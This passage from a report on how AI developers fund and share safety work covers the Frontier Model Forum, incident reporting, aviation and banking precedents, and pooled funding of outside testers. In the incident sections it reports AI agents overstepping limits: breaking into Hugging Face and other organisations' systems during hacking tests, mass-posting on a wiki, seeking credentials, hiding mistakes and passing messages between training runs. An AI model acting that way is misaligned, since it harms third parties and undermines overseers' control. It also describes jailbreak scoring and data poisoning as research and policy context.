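Microsoft contributes to all four schemes; Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to three each; Google to two; and Meta to one. The developers therefore don't divide neatly into payers and free riders. The simple economic model, in which the developer with the most to gain pays for everything, clearly fails here, since six companies pay into the Forum. They may do so because members get private advantages, such as a seat on the board and a part in its information-sharing agreement. The model's other prediction, that the total will be too small, is harder to dismiss.

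The amounts are small for these companies. Microsoft's revenue was about $245 billion in the twelve months covered by the Forum's first tax return, so it took in the probable fee of $500,000 in just over a minute. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, so its gift to the Alignment Project equaled about five hours of revenue. Both companies have grown since, so the fractions are now even smaller.

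A company's revenue is a poor guide to how much testing it needs, so it is better to compare the developers' pooled cash with the prices of tests. METR's proposal for two biology trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at the 2025 price, more than the Forum's entire revenue in fiscal 2025, and would cover only one kind of danger. By this measure, the pooled cash falls well short of what a regular programme of expensive tests would need. Philanthropy is now a much larger source of money for outside testing. Donors' commitments to METR alone, about $71 million over six months, come to almost six times the AI Safety Fund.

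Some developers also use tests that they did not fund. xAI, which is not among the named backers of the AI Safety Fund, reported a score on the Virology Capabilities Test in its 2025 model card for Grok 4. This fits the definition of free riding, but it is also what the funders wanted, since the test is open to safety teams that paid nothing. If an accident at xAI would hurt the whole industry, the companies that paid are better off when xAI runs the test. Free riding does damage when nobody builds a test because each developer is waiting for another to pay, and those missing tests don't show up in model cards.

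A company's absence from a list also doesn't prove that it contributes little. Developers don't publish most of their internal spending on safety. Google is missing from the Alignment Project but runs a large safety research programme of its own and publishes some of the results, which rivals can read. A developer could also give heavily to universities or independent testers without joining any of these schemes. To show that a company was free riding, outsiders would need to know what it spends in total, how much of that helps others, and whether it cut its spending because someone else was paying, and no developer publishes all of this.

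### Too small, or still young?

In 2023 Futurism called the Forum "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules. That criticism applies more to standards than to grants, since researchers can use a good test even if nobody is required to run it. Who controls the money is a more serious concern. All six directors named in the annual report work for member companies, most of them in policy or public affairs. They oversee the budget for work that could embarrass their employers, and there is no outside director to object if an uncomfortable project goes unfunded. Stan reported in September 2026 that three of the founders also plan a separate standards authority, so they may not see the Forum as the place for stricter rules.

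The Forum's defenders can reply that it has existed for little more than three years and that its accounts leave out much of what members contribute. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, many on how to design and report safety evaluations. Security experts from the member companies contributed to its framework for scoring jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways round a model's safeguards. The framework scores each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, and how easy it is to find and use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. A common scale lets a developer compare a rival's finding with its own and fix the worse one first.

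A senior security engineer at one of these companies may well cost as much in a year as the Forum's probable fee, so a few lent part-time could be worth more than the fee. But staff time mostly produces guidance, and projects that need a laboratory, paid participants or outside experts still need cash.

Another part of the defence is that good projects are scarcer than money. Some evidence supports this: the Forum left half its first-year income unspent, and METR says that skilled people are the main limit on running more biology trials. The second round of the AI Safety Fund is evidence against it, since roughly 90 or more proposals went without a grant. Many may have been weak, but if only ten were worth funding, average-sized grants for them would have cost about $4.7 million, or less than $0.8 million from each of the Forum's six members.

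## How do AI developers share incidents and vulnerabilities?

An incident database is cheap to build compared with a laboratory trial, but money alone can't secure the reports it needs. Often only the company whose model was involved can report an incident, and it risks lawsuits, attention from regulators and lost customers by reporting, while its rivals get most of the benefit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) explains that a developer can revise its own safety rules when it hears of risks found elsewhere. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that incident reports can help people judge whether safeguards work and estimate risks for insurance.

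Suppose a report would save each of five rivals $0.5 million but cost the company that files it $1 million. The rivals would save $2.5 million in total, but the company is better off not filing it. The rivals could in principle cover the company's loss by paying $0.2 million each, but they don't know that it has anything to report, and a standing offer to pay for reports would reward companies for having accidents.

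A member's failure to report an incident or vulnerability is also harder to detect than an unpaid fee. Making reports a condition of access works only if someone else, such as a victim, an employee or an outside tester, can reveal what a member left out.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with each other. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt the model, for instance by jailbreaking it or poisoning its training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and this category includes information about who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm,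 such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop shared evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses.

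The update doesn't give the number of reports, which members sent them or how quickly anyone acted on them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already found details of the agreement's use "unclear". The members may exchange hundreds of reports a month or a handful a year, and one company may supply most of them. The Forum could publish a yearly total without revealing secrets.

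The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May 2026 it still described this as work in progress. The delay matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

Members share information most easily when they are the victims. According to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to exchange details of adversarial distillation, in which outsiders covertly train smaller models on the outputs of a company's model. A company risks little embarrassment by reporting that someone tried to copy its product, and all three want the copying to stop. It is much more awkward for a company to report that its own staff left a test environment open to the internet. Such a mistake also doesn't fit clearly into any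 of the three categories, unless what the model did next revealed a worrying ability.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. Slides of the same title that the Forum prepared for a government workshop the same week confirm that the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

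The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. It therefore wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, deadlines that leave time for analysis, and voluntary channels for near misses. The point about incentives is sound, but reporting laws would bind the Forum's own members, who would benefit from narrow definitions even if the voluntary channels didn't work.

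### How news of the Hugging Face break-in spread

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The table shows how the news reached other companies.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool sent OpenAI an alert, one of several early warning signs | OpenAI, which failed to act on them |
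| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | The police and the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realised that its own models were responsible | The two companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its role | Everyone, including its rivals |
| 23 July | Anthropic began checking its own tests | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified its testing partner and began contacting three affected organisations | Those it could reach |
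| 30 July | Anthropic published its findings | Everyone |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert, citing OpenAI's own technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public notice, published before the company knew whose model had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the notice but took four more days to connect the attack with its own test.

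OpenAI identified itself one day after making that connection. However, it had less to gain from silence than a company usually does, because the victim had already disclosed the break-in publicly and reported it to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how a developer can use such a disclosure from a rival. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. It found all three within a day of starting. The two organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing, so the incidents might have gone undetected without the review.

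The warning that prompted Anthropic's review was public. None of the three companies mentioned the Forum's channel in its July account, although a confidential exchange might leave no public trace. OpenAI could not have sent a useful warning through the channel in June, because it had not yet understood what its models were doing. The Forum's brief cautions that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond, and the same is true of an agreement to share.

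Some information went directly to the companies concerned. OpenAI (2026) reported a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to that company, which could then fix it for every customer. Hugging Face told commercial AI providers that their safeguards had blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, because the models could not distinguish investigators from attackers. It had used an open-weight model instead.

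### What public databases miss

Public collections gather reports from elsewhere, so they don't depend on members to come forward. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are news stories, and editors group those that describe the same event. A US nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the database with grants, donations and volunteers' time. The database holds more than 1,000 incidents. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 from 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

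The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI incidents monitor in 2023. Its software searches the world's news for stories about AI causing harm or nearly doing so, then sorts them by type. Governments fund the OECD, so no developer has to pay for the monitor or agree to appear in it. Automation lets the monitor cover far more stories than volunteers could read, but also makes the count depend on what journalists choose to write about.

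Both collections are useful for following deepfakes, fraud and faulty decisions by software already in use, since these have victims who can complain. They are much weaker on what happens inside developers. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which models hid mistakes, looked for other people's credentials or passed messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. The earliest dated from October 2025, but a collection built from the news could not record any of them until OpenAI published them in September 2026.

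Even when news gets out, it rarely includes what another developer most needs, such as the instructions the model received, the controls that failed and the logs. A short news report was enough to make Anthropic look for similar cases, but a company needs technical details to fix a particular weakness, and publishing them might also help attackers. This is the best argument for a confidential channel alongside the public ones.

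### Does sharing lead companies to spend less on their own protection?

Economists studied this problem when US industries began setting up centres to exchange information about cyberattacks. In *Sharing information on computer systems security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn found that companies that share information spend less on their own security, because each can rely partly on what the others discover. Their overall protection can rise or fall as a result.

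In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, look for flaws in their models. Each stops spending once it has $10 million worth of protection, from its own work or its rival's. If they share, each benefits from a quarter of the other's spending.

| Arrangement | A spends ($M) | B spends ($M) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |
| Both share | 8 | 8 |
| B shares, A keeps quiet | 7.5 | 10 |

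If both share, each spends $8 million and gets the other $2 million of protection from its rival, so both save money and are as safe as before. But A can save another $0.5 million by withholding its findings while B shares. B then has to do all its own work, which gives A more to use. B has the same incentive, and if both withhold, each spends $10 million again. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn also concluded that without some added incentive, companies will take what others share and withhold their own findings.

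Gal-Or and Ghose's *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) is more optimistic. In their model, companies also compete for customers, and sharing security information and spending on security reinforce each other. Companies gain more from sharing when they are large and when their products are close substitutes. Both conditions describe frontier developers fairly well.

In July, for example, shared information led Anthropic to do more safety work. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests, searched its records and promised closer monitoring. The two models may apply to different kinds of information. A list of working jailbreaks can replace some of the work a company would have done to find them, whereas a company that hears about an unexpected accident learns of a danger it had not been checking for. If so, developers should worry less about complacency when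 they exchange accident reports than when they exchange lists of known attacks.

### How aviation and banking encourage reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' crews.

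The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore took over collecting the reports in 1976, and the FAA paid for the work.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System offers protection from penalties in exchange for information. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots with a recent violation on their record. NASA removes identifying details before it adds reports to a public database, and sends alerts to people who can fix urgent hazards. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.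 Its budget has typically been a few million dollars a year, and even $5 million would be about $50 a report.

The Forum's channel has none of the three features that made aviation reporting work. It can't offer immunity from a regulator, and its directors work for the member companies, whose dues fund it. A government could supply all three features, but AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots. If one of the Forum's six members filed an anonymous report, each of the others would have only five suspects, and a description of the model might identify the company. Individual pilots can also report without their airline's consent, whereas the Forum's agreement is between companies.

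Banks have a closer equivalent to the Forum. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, founded in 1999, has about 5,000 member institutions in more than 70 countries and an income of tens of millions of dollars a year. Dues rise with a firm's size, and in the 2010s they ranged from a few hundred dollars a year for small banks to around $50,000 for the largest members. In 2003, when membership was far smaller, the US Treasury paid $2 million to improve the centre's systems.

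The centre shows that direct competitors will exchange warnings for decades if both small and large firms can afford the price. The Forum's probable fee of $500,000 would deter a small developer, so a separate, cheaper subscription for warnings alone would help the Forum admit non-members. But the banks mostly report attacks by criminals, which threaten all of them and are not wholly their fault. Their example is therefore good evidence that AI companies could share information about jailbreaks and threats, but weaker evidence that they would disclose their own models' misbehaviour.

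Legal protection also helps companies share information. In 2015, Congress passed some protections for companies that share technical signs of cyberattacks. In June 2026, Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what developers can exchange under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

### What reporting laws change

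California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Both laws set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which gives developers a financial reason to report.

Such fines are small compared with the cost of a damaging disclosure. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident. The company would probably worry more about public anger at a cover-up. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The amendments also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, although contractors may be among the few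 people who know about an incident.

The definition of an incident matters even more than the fine. The same amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm. Under the final law, for example, a developer must report losing control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the break-in was reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. If lawyers can't agree on whether such a prominent event was reportable, a company that would rather stay silent can easily justify not reporting an incident.

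Europe has a similar gap. Agents from OpenAI wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki, and Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks without disclosing it. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. This case is a better test of voluntary disclosure than the break-in, because no victim had announced an attack and called the police.

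OpenAI has since set its own deadlines. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the company aims to publish simple ones within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer, so another case like the one involving Hugging Face would probably have no fixed deadline. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders, but the company still makes the final decision.

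OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). That is consistent with the economic incentives, since a company that discloses alone looks worse than rivals that don't, and a rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage.

Even a stronger law would not automatically inform other developers. SB 53 reports go to the state and are exempt from public-records requests. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are also confidential. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised summary of incidents once a year. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public notice,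 but a rival that relied on the annual summary could wait months for the same warning.

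## Who should choose and pay outside testers?

An outside tester can reveal a problem that a developer would rather keep quiet, but a tester hired by that developer may lose the contract for doing so. Suppose the contract is worth $1 million a year and a harsh report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. The report then costs the tester $400,000 on average in the next year alone. The tester can avoid that loss without lying, for example by accepting a narrow scope or leaving a doubtful finding out of the summary.

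Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, and finds that 68% were internal. The same outside groups work with several developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

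The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the tester. The best evidence on whether this works comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid only about $480 for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took this as a sign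 that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

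Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran unannounced checks at factories under the old rules, so they could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

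Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of factories over the limit for particles in the air, while repeat checks found 59% over it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new ones applied, so better auditors don't explain the change.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts and many stayed over the limit. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off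 utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and pay for accuracy together, so it can't show how much each contributed. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new rules, with no similar jump at the others. This is weaker evidence of its effect, because the researchers did not randomise the timing and something else may have changed at that moment. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because without random assignment a factory could still shop for a lenient auditor, and without checks an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the work.

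Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300. They measured results for only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people checking them. The money in the pool was raised for the study, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when the audited companies pay into it themselves.

### Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund

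Koivula and Tlaie propose a pool of that kind for AI. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, and philanthropists could add to it. The fund would choose and pay the testers and move them to a different developer after a set period. In July 2025, they put top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what large listed US companies pay for a financial audit.

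Spending has grown since. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the leading companies as spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. The formula raises $50 million for every $100 billion, so it would yield $150 million a year on combined spending of $300 billion and $300 million on $600 billion. A single company spending $200 billion would owe $100 million, twice the top of the original range. If only half of the spending counted as general-purpose AI, these sums would halve, but the lower combined total, $75 million a year, would still be about six times the whole AI Safety Fund and enough for 39 biology trials like Active Site's.

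Capital spending is an awkward base, as the earlier comparison of contribution formulas showed, because it excludes rented computers. A developer that bought $1 billion of equipment and rented $40 billion of computing would pay $0.5 million. Charging the rent at the same rate would add $20 million, but the computers' owner might already have paid into the fund when it built them. The testing budget would also halve if AI capital spending halved in a slump, although the models already in use would be no safer. A reserve of a year's income would reduce the cut.

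A pooled fund makes each tester less dependent on the developer it tests, but the fund itself still depends on the developers. If one company supplied $100 million of a $150 million budget, the fund's managers would hesitate to send that company the toughest testers, for fear it would withdraw its money. Paying several years' contributions in advance would reduce that risk. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. But Meridian had announced its closure the month before they wrote, and control of that fund passed to the developers' association.

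The proposal also leaves out unannounced repeat tests and pay for accuracy, which were both part of the Gujarat package. It calls for approved methods and a second person's review, but relies more on rotation, which the old Gujarat system also had, without much benefit. The fund could add repeat checks fairly easily for question sets. If it paid for 20 assessments at $1 million each, repeating a fifth of them would cost up to $4 million. Red-teaming is harder to check, because two honest teams can find different weaknesses in the same model. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist David Rahman that might help, in which the employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. The fund could ask a developer to plant a known flaw in a test copy of its safeguards, although the developer would have to keep it secret from the testers.

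Joining the fund would be voluntary. In Gujarat, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet roughly 30% of the factories in the study submitted none in a given year. An AI developer that disliked its assigned testers could refuse them access or leave the fund with few consequences. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions for companies that retaliate against testers, but the fund could impose few. They hope that insurers will eventually offer discounts to companies that accept outside assessment, though they acknowledge that AI risks may be too widespread for insurers to price in the usual way.

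### Embedded testers and hired auditors

In late 2026, developers gave more outside evaluators access but still chose them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun work as embedded evaluators. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with its four embedded assessors.

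The table compares these arrangements with the other main proposals and promises.

| Arrangement | Who selects the tester? | Who pays? | Who can hold back findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, mostly from donations; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Anthropic can redact, but METR can disclose that it did |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI offers payment, which METR declines | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays |
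| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | The developer | Left open, but payment can't depend on findings | The developer, on listed grounds and within a time limit |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Left open; reports go to a committee of the company's board |
| AI Assessment Fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Left open, with protection for trade secrets |

METR's position shows that independence requires more than separate funding. It takes no payment from Anthropic, but it can't do its testing without Anthropic's permission. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts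 some of them. A pooled fund would not change any of this unless its members also agreed in advance to admit whichever testers it chose.

A developer's right to redact has already limited what an outside tester could publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A pool would make the problem worse in one respect, since rivals would be paying for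 evidence that they must not see. The fund's managers would therefore need to keep full reports away from member companies, including any with seats on the fund's board.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They ask developers to use several testing groups, none of which they own, govern or do other significant business with. They also want testers to have the access of a senior employee doing similar work, to be able to speak directly to the board, and to have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. A pool could provide such funding more easily than a single developer. The letter's limits on redaction are looser than they first appear, because developers may remove material to protect critical intellectual property interests. Anthropic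 could probably have justified many of its cuts on that ground.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) goes further on publication. It recommends detailed public reports at least every three months, with the tester controlling the text and free to state whether a redaction affects the conclusions. It also recommends that serious concerns a developer doesn't resolve go to its board and, eventually, to a government body.

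The White House accord is vaguer. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each promised to bring in an independent external auditor to assess its safety controls. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December but have no deadline for finishing the audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

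Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to commission an outside audit every year, as Charnock and colleagues note, and the law firm Morrison Foerster dates the first audits to 2028. Unlike the accord, the law makes auditing compulsory, but the developer still retains the auditor, as the Gujarat factories did. The audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, so a developer could pass it and still have a dangerous model. A pool could supply these auditors too, if the state accepted an auditor chosen by the fund as one that the developer had retained.

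### Rationing scarce testers

All these plans rely on the same small group of people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field with a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. If six developers each hosted a six-person team, the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people with rare skills. When METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

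Random assignment, which was central to the Gujarat reform, makes little difference when only one group can do the job. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. If SecureBio is the only group with the right biologists, a random draw will pick SecureBio every time. Frequent rotation is also inefficient, because each new team has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer's internal systems are surely harder to learn than a textile plant's.

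A pool would also have to decide which developers to serve first. Suppose it has three red-teamers for four weeks, or 12 weeks of work, and three developers, A, B and C, plan releases at the end of the month. They request a total of 20 weeks at $20,000 a week, which covers the pool's cost. The table shows three ways to divide the 12 available weeks. In the queue column, A books first and C last. In the price column, the pool raises its fee to $50,000 a week, and the developers cut their requests until the total fits within 12 weeks.

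| Developer | Weeks requested | Queue | Price | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a rich company with a minor upgrade | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| B, with a much more capable model | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C, a small company about to publish its weights | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A queue is simple, but it rewards developers for booking early and asking for more than they need. If companies had to finish testing before release, A could book spare weeks to hold up its rivals. The pool could discourage this by keeping a deposit when a developer cancels. A higher price discourages waste and brings in $600,000 instead of $240,000, which the pool could spend on training. But the testers then go to the developer with the most money, and C, whose release nobody can take back, goes untested. Developers decide how much to pay based on their own losses from an accident, not everybody else's.

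Rationing by risk puts the testers where they are likely to prevent the most harm, but the pool must judge the risk before the testing that would reveal it. Developers that wanted to avoid scrutiny would describe their models as minor upgrades. The pool could use signs of risk that are harder to disguise, such as scores on a shared question set and whether the developer plans to publish the weights. A sensible compromise would be to reserve most of the testing weeks for the riskiest releases and sell the rest.

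The developers could also delay the last release. Three people can do 20 weeks of work in just under seven weeks, so a delay of less than three weeks would let every model get the testing its developer asked for. No developer in a race wants to wait, but a pool with a published timetable could at least encourage members to spread out their releases.

In the short run, pooling mostly moves existing testers around. Suppose only 50 people in the world can do a certain kind of red-teaming and a fund has $25 million to hire them, or $500,000 each. If the budget doubles and there are still only 50, the fund may just end up paying each of them $1 million. Some might come from developers' own safety teams, which would strengthen outside testing but weaken internal testing. Moving testers between rivals also takes time, because they may have to sit out a cooling-off period, which Charnock and colleagues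 list among the ways to protect trade secrets. If each tester changed developer twice a year and sat out a month each time, the pool would lose a sixth of its testers' working time.

Over several years, a pool could increase the supply of testers if its income were steady enough to train people who would otherwise not enter the field. It could also save experts' time by giving some of their work to others. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, from assurance professionals, who are trained to check controls and records. If four weeks of a ten-week assessment go to checking records, giving that part to auditors would let the experts do five technical reviews in the time they now spend on three. Standard contracts, which Charnock and colleagues also suggest, would save time because testers and developers would not have to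 negotiate access for each assessment.

### Do developers act on the findings?

More testing is worth paying for only if something changes as a result. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation groups since March 2023. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings, of which 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company.

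Under this strict standard, a response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that fixed the problem without saying so would look the same as one that ignored it, and developers can have good reasons not to describe a security fix. The share of warnings that companies ignored may therefore be much lower than 86%. Still, the figure means that a fund usually couldn't tell from public information whether its money had made a model safer.

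That uncertainty affects what a fund should buy. If each significant finding cost $500,000, a fund with $10 million would get 20 of them. At the rate in the Belfer Center's study, about three would lead to a documented fix, at roughly $3.6 million each. Doubling that rate would halve the cost per fix without more testing. A fund could therefore do better by spending part of its budget on follow-up than by paying for more first assessments. It could require members to publish a reply to every serious finding within a set time and pay the tester to check the fix. If each return visit cost a fifth of the original work, following up all 20 findings would add $2 million.

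The factories in Gujarat cut their pollution where an honest report could lead to severe penalties. AI companies rarely face that prospect. The Belfer Center tracked whether 211 adverse findings influenced public policy. Forty had some documented influence, and only one led to binding action. A voluntary fund could expel a developer that ignored its testers, but expulsion would also end the testing.

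## What do shared research bodies in other industries show?

Rival companies in other industries have jointly paid for research, tests and inspections for decades. Six US bodies covering computer chips, electricity, drugs, car exhaust, nuclear power and chemicals show what kept members paying and when the shared work changed members' behavior.

### SEMATECH: a fee on sales and a federal match

In 1987, after Japanese companies had taken much of the world chip market, 14 US chipmakers formed SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. It sold no chips. Much of its early work was buying and testing new manufacturing equipment and telling members the results, so they didn't each have to test the same machines. Members lent it about 220 of its 400 technical staff.

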